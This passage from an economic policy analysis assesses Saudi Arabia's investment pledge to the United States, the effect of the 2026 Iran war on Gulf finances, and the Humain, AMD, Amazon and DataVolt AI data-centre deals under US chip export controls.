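American goods exports to Saudi Arabia rose by about a quarter in the year to February 2026, according to Callen's *The Trump Presidency, Iran War, and U.S.-Gulf Economic Relationship*. This is much faster than the 10% growth he had called optimistic, and is the best evidence that ties did deepen after Trump returned to office. But the increase is small in dollars. The United States exported $13.2 billion of goods to the kingdom in 2024, and a quarter of that is $3.3 billion. If exports of goods and services together grew by 25% in each of the four years, they would total about $177 billion and leave $423 billion for investment to cover.

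Callen found little new direct investment in the United States in 2025 from the six Gulf monarchies together, and did not give a separate Saudi figure. The data show no early surge, but companies take years to plan and build factories, so one year is too short to judge whether the pledges will be met.

The US Treasury publishes monthly figures on the American financial assets, such as shares, bonds and bank deposits, held by Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the UAE. The combined value of the three countries' holdings rose by $114 billion during the first year of Trump's term, but only because prices rose. Together, the three sold slightly more than they bought. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and in the first months of the war Saudi investors sold $19 billion of American financial assets and UAE investors sold $15 billion.

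These figures miss a large amount of Saudi investment held through offshore centres. If a Saudi investor buys American shares through a company in the Cayman Islands, the Treasury records the Cayman Islands as the owner. In early 2025 Callen estimated the missing amount by dividing the American securities held through four offshore centres (Bermuda, the Cayman Islands, Ireland and Luxembourg) among countries in proportion to their identified holdings. This added almost $110 billion to the $350 billion that the Treasury could identify as Saudi. For the Gulf as a whole, he later put the gap at over $400 billion.

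Some Saudi buying since the forum may therefore be hidden, but probably not enough to keep the pledge on schedule. Investing $475 billion in four years means about $119 billion a year, so Saudi investors would have to buy more through offshore companies in one year than the total Callen estimated they already held that way.

### The war and the PIF's new priorities

The war closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf, and American goods exports to the six Gulf monarchies fell by 30% in March to May 2026 compared with a year earlier. Over the same months, American imports from the Gulf as a whole fell, but imports from Saudi Arabia rose by 33%, probably because the kingdom can pump oil overland to the Red Sea. Oil shipments count as trade under the pledge, but the White House did not advertise them.

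In March 2026, Dawn's *Gulf countries reviewing US investments amid Iran war* cited a Financial Times report in which a Gulf official said strained budgets could affect investment pledges to foreign states. The official said three of the four big Gulf economies had discussed the problem together, but would not name them. The same month, the PIF's governor told investors in Miami that Saudi finances remained "strong, stable, and resilient" (Arab Center Washington DC, *Protection or Vulnerability*).

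He had some grounds for saying so, since war also makes oil more expensive. Aramco's profits rose by 26% in the first quarter. The Council on Foreign Relations argued that Gulf money would keep flowing to the United States, even if the flow shrank in 2026, because the region runs large current account surpluses. But Saudi Arabia was in deficit before the war, so the argument applies better to its richer neighbours.

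The fighting has since reached the kingdom's infrastructure. Ahmed (2026), in *Iran War Threatens the Economies of Trump's Gulf Allies*, reported that American and Iranian forces resumed strikes at the end of August after a pause of more than a month. Callen had called the fall in trade and the asset sales probably a "bump in the road", but warned that rebuilding might keep more Gulf capital at home. He later expected attacks on the pipeline to the Red Sea and other Saudi targets to cause a deeper economic contraction in 2026 than he had forecast.

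The PIF was already moving that way. In mid-April its board approved a strategy for 2026–30 that plans to keep about 80% of its investment in Saudi Arabia, up from a target of 70% for the previous five years, according to AGSI's *The PIF's 2026-30 Strategy Emerges Amid Heightened Regional Tensions, Uncertainty*. PIF (2026) described the change as moving beyond "capital deployment at scale" towards getting better results from what it owns. It has stopped funding LIV Golf, its expensive professional golf league.

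The PIF invests only 20% of its money abroad. If it alone had to supply the $119 billion a year, it would have to invest nearly $600 billion a year in total, even if all its foreign investment went to America. Its entire portfolio is worth a little over $900 billion. Other Saudi investors could contribute, but the PIF is the country's main vehicle for this kind of spending.

In July 2026 the PIF signed a memorandum of understanding with the Export-Import Bank of the United States, a government agency that helps foreigners buy American exports. Arab News' *PIF signs $15bn financing deal with US EXIM to support strategic projects* (2026) described a framework for up to $15 billion of long-term credit, which companies owned by the PIF could use to buy American goods and services. This would help with the trade half of the pledge, but it involves an American agency supporting credit for Saudi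 companies, not Saudi investment in America.

In October 2026, seventeen months after the forum, the two countries were still discussing how to turn investment opportunities into projects. Fahad Al-Saif, by then the Saudi investment minister, discussed this at a meeting of the US-Saudi Business Council. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia, US discuss turning investment opportunities into projects* (2026) reported that the number of American investment licences in the kingdom had risen from 371 in 2025 to about 530 in 2026. Shihabi could fairly cite that as evidence of his web of ties, although the licences are for American investment in Saudi Arabia. The same report put trade between the two countries at $357 billion in total from 2015 to 2024. In November, Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia unveils $136B in industry deals as Iran war strains economy* (2026) described a package of planned industrial deals,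 another large demand on capital within Saudi Arabia and nearly five times the size of a similar package in 2024.

Neither government appears to have published a tally of what Saudi Arabia has spent under the pledge. Riyadh Daily's *PIF and US EXIM sign MoU for up to $15 billion* reports the PIF's claim that it and its companies have bought $65 billion of American goods and services since 2017, but most of that period came before the pledge. For the UAE, Semafor reported a business council's count of more than $100 billion of trade and investment deals with the United States in the year after Trump's visit, but that count measures announcements rather than money spent.

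## The AI agreements announced around the forum

AI made up a fairly small part of the $600 billion announcement. The only priced item the White House labelled as AI was the Saudi developer DataVolt's $20 billion plan for the United States, about 7% of the itemised total. The $80 billion technology item, about 28% of that total, may overlap with DataVolt's plan and presumably includes some other AI investment, but the White House described it only as investment in "cutting-edge transformative technologies".

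The White House's list does not include the best-known AI deal of the day, Nvidia's with Humain, perhaps because Nvidia did not announce a price. The deal sends American chips to Saudi Arabia rather than Saudi money into American projects, but that cannot fully explain the omission, because the White House did count Saudi purchases of gas turbines and aircraft.

### What the companies announced

The PIF launched Humain the day before the forum to run data centres, rent out computing power, develop Arabic-language AI models and sell applications built on them. Humain's agreements that week, which were separate from DataVolt's plan, included deals with Nvidia, AMD and Amazon.

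| Agreement | Announced size | Timetable | Location | Wording about the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and Humain | 18,000 GB300 chips first, then several hundred thousand processors and up to 500 megawatts | Five years | Saudi Arabia | Humain "is making a major investment"; no price |
| AMD and Humain | 500 megawatts | Five years | Saudi Arabia and the United States | The parties "will invest up to $10B" |
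| Amazon and Humain | More than $5 billion | None given | Saudi Arabia | "plans to invest" |
| DataVolt | $20 billion | None given | United States | "moving forward with plans to invest" |

AMD's wording is the firmest of the four, but "up to" sets a maximum and no minimum.

The Nvidia chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do most AI computing. The GB300 was the company's most advanced product at the time. NVIDIA (2025) said that Humain would begin with a supercomputer of 18,000 GB300s. In a second release that day, NVIDIA (2025) announced up to 5,000 more chips of the same Blackwell generation for the Saudi government's data and AI authority.

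Companies describe data centres by how much power they can draw at any moment, measured in megawatts, because the power supply limits how many chips a building can run. The figure does not show which chips are installed, or whether any are yet. It can also be ambiguous, because some companies count only the computing equipment and others include cooling. Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund, a state lender, wants data centres to draw at most 1.4 times the power of their computing equipment, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). By that standard, 500 megawatts of computing equipment could need up to 700 megawatts from the grid.

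Humain's later plans indicate how many chips a megawatt can power. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) gives 14 megawatts for about 6,000 Blackwell GPUs and 70 megawatts for about 21,000 of the next generation, Vera Rubin. That is 2.3 to 3.3 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the surrounding equipment. At those rates, 500 megawatts would run between 150,000 and 215,000 GPUs, so the estimate of "several hundred thousand" was optimistic. The first 18,000 would need around 42 megawatts, a twelfth of the planned capacity.

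AMD (2025) said its computing centres with Humain would stretch from the kingdom to the United States, so some of the money could end up in America. AMD is also one of the six companies in the White House's $80 billion item, which may therefore include this deal. In its release, AMD did not say how the two companies would divide the $10 billion, and it listed export regulations and licensing among the risks. It promised "multi-exaflop capacity by early 2026", but exaflops measure calculating speed and are hard to compare with 500 megawatts. Middle East AI News' *Saudi forms AI-focused $10B joint venture with AMD* reported a clearer first target of 50 megawatts by the end of 2025.

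Amazon's deal was for an "AI Zone" in Saudi Arabia, with dedicated servers, cloud services and training. Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN announce groundbreaking AI Zone to accelerate AI adoption* called the $5 billion a joint investment, again without giving each side's share. This was in addition to the $5.3 billion Amazon was already spending on a group of ordinary cloud data centres in the kingdom. In both cases American money was going to Saudi Arabia, while the White House was promoting Saudi investment in the United States.

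Of the AI agreements, only DataVolt's plan matched the headline promise of Saudi investment in the United States. The company was founded in 2023 and belongs to Vision Invest, a Saudi holding company. Bisnow, a property news site, reported that the projects would be DataVolt's first in the United States, and that neither the company nor the administration had given their location or scale.

Within a day, DataVolt had also signed an agreement with Supermicro, an American server maker, to equip its campuses in both countries, according to AIwire's *DataVolt Partners with Supermicro for AI Data Center Expansion* (2025). Datacentre Solutions' *DataVolt announces landmark deal with Supermicro* valued that agreement at $20 billion. The match with the White House's $20 billion figure may be a coincidence, but if the White House was counting this agreement, part of that sum is for servers in Saudi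 Arabia.

### Why the chips needed a licence

Humain needed a US government licence to buy GB300s. Under a 2018 law, the Commerce Department keeps a list of sensitive technologies and can require a licence to export them. Since October 2022 it has repeatedly tightened the controls on advanced chips to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The controls also cover sales to other countries, because buyers there could pass the chips on to China. Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN* described Blackwell chips as tightly restricted ever since they became available.

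In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a much broader regulation, the AI diffusion rule. It sorted countries into tiers, set licensing terms for each, and added controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. AP's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* described the rule as an attempt to balance national security against the economic interests of chipmakers and other countries. The rule required companies to comply from 15 May 2025.

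The Commerce Department abandoned the rule on the day of the forum, two days before that deadline. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that it would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Officials told enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a replacement.

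This had a limited effect on the Saudi deals. The department cancelled requirements that were about to start, but the older licensing controls remained, and Humain waited another six months for permission to buy its chips.

The department had not formally repealed the diffusion rule either. A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) also concluded that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress. The department had drafted a separate regulation that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, but withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip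 Permits* (2026). It rescinded most of the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026.

### Sacks's case and the objections to it

Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, urged the forum to get allies building on American technology, which was the administration's reason for selling it. To win the AI race, he said, "we have to build the biggest partner ecosystem". A country that builds its data centres around American chips also trains its engineers on them and writes software for them, so it has reasons to keep buying. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls the approach "compute diplomacy".

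The argument is strongest if Saudi Arabia would otherwise buy Chinese chips. The administration evidently took that possibility seriously, because the Commerce Department warned companies on the day of the forum about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend AI chips. But Fortune (2025) listed Humain's other chip partners as AMD, Qualcomm and Groq, all of them American. Sacks could say this is the result he wanted. It also suggests that Humain strongly preferred American chips, in which case Washington could have asked for a lot in return.

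Critics worry most about China. Fortune noted that Saudi Arabia has agreements with China on transferring defence technology, and that Saudi companies including Aramco have spoken openly about using models from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. The chips could help Chinese companies if someone shipped them to China, or if a data centre in Saudi Arabia rented computing time to a Chinese customer over the internet.

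The usual reply to concerns about diversion is that governments can require inspections and records, and that large racks of servers are easier to count than loose chips. The Commerce Department issued guidance on diversion on 13 May 2025 and later attached security and reporting conditions to Humain's licence. But counting racks does not prevent remote access. The department had warned about American chips being used to train and run Chinese models, which is a weaker measure than a licence requirement.

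The administration eventually accepted much of this second objection. Its November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips for any data centre, anywhere in the world, that the supplier knows will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Linked sites count together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's computing across several buildings. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Humain can still sell to Chinese companies below the threshold. The rule also depends on what suppliers know about their customers, which will be hard to check.

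The other main objection is that computing power that could have been built in the United States will be built abroad, where Washington has less control over it. Humain's agreement with AMD and its later plans include American sites, and American companies earn money from the chips either way. But *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (The National, October 2026) reported that 50 of the 84 megawatts in Humain's latest plan were for an unnamed American customer. This is what the critics predicted, although so far on a small scale. The war with Iran has made the concern more serious, since Saudi data centres are now much closer to the fighting than American ones.

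### What the companies had delivered by late 2026

The licence came on 19 November 2025, the day of that month's forum. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised Humain and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements". The department did not publish these, and said it was still discussing them with the companies.

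The allowance was almost twice the 18,000 chips that Nvidia had announced in May. But on the same day, HUMAIN (2025) raised its goal to as many as 600,000 Nvidia GPUs within three years, in Saudi Arabia and, for the first time, the United States. The licence covered about 6% of that number. GPUs installed in the United States need no export licence, but Humain did not say how many would go there. At the power use per GPU in its later plans, 600,000 GPUs would need 1,400 to 2,000 megawatts.

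Eleven months later, Humain announced the 84-megawatt expansion, with about 27,000 GPUs. It planned to start installing the 6,000 Blackwell GPUs in the last quarter of 2026. The 21,000 Vera Rubin GPUs were due in mid-2027, but those projects still depended on final agreements. EconoTimes noted that Humain had not said whether the expansion was part of its earlier targets or added to them. Humain and Nvidia do not appear to have announced that the 18,000-chip supercomputer is running.

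The licence might soon become a constraint. It is measured in GB300 equivalents, so a faster chip presumably uses up more of the allowance. After 6,000 Blackwell GPUs, about 29,000 equivalents would remain for the 21,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, which is too few if each counts as more than about 1.4 GB300s. But Humain or its American customer may get another licence.

AMD is further along. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported in September that systems using the company's MI355X GPUs were running and serving customers. AMD, Humain and the network equipment maker Cisco plan to add up to 250 megawatts from 2027. Their joint venture aims for 1,000 megawatts by 2030, double the original 500, but most of it has yet to be built.

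Combs (2026) reported in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* that Amazon's ordinary cloud data centres were due to open by the end of 2026. They were under way before the forum, so they are not evidence that the AI Zone is progressing. In November 2025, Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership* (2025) set out a plan for up to 150,000 AI chips in the zone. In May 2026, HUMAIN still called the $5 billion a "joint plan".

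Aramco completed its purchase of 49% of Humain on 1 November 2026, leaving the PIF with 51%, and is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash this year. A week later the National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million. Up to $293 million of this is for GPUs, enough for about 25 megawatts, and the rest is for substations and power lines that could eventually serve 1,000 megawatts. Nexithon Technologies argues that the kingdom is short of grid connections rather than chip announcements, so paying for the grid first makes sense. However, Humain could build the connections and then have too few customers to use them.

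These contracts also give a rough idea of the cost. The GPU loan works out at $11.7 million per megawatt. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) put the construction of another Humain site, in Riyadh, at about $1 billion, or $10 million per megawatt. If the loan covers the full price of the GPUs, the total is nearly $22 million per megawatt, close to the $20 million in AMD's original announcement. At that rate, Humain's goal of 3,000 megawatts by 2030 would cost about $65 billion, and Aramco's cash would pay for only about 120 megawatts. In October 2026 Humain was still looking for a contractor for the Riyadh site.

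DataVolt has also made progress, but in Saudi Arabia, where it and Humain are building 100 megawatts of a data centre's planned 360-megawatt first phase at Oxagon, Neom's industrial district. Nebius, a cloud company, may take up to half of the 100 megawatts. MEA Tech Watch's *HUMAIN and DataVolt begin 100MW AI data centre development at NEOM’s Oxagon* gives 2028 as the completion date. DataVolt does not appear to have named a site in the United States or reported spending any of the $20 billion there.
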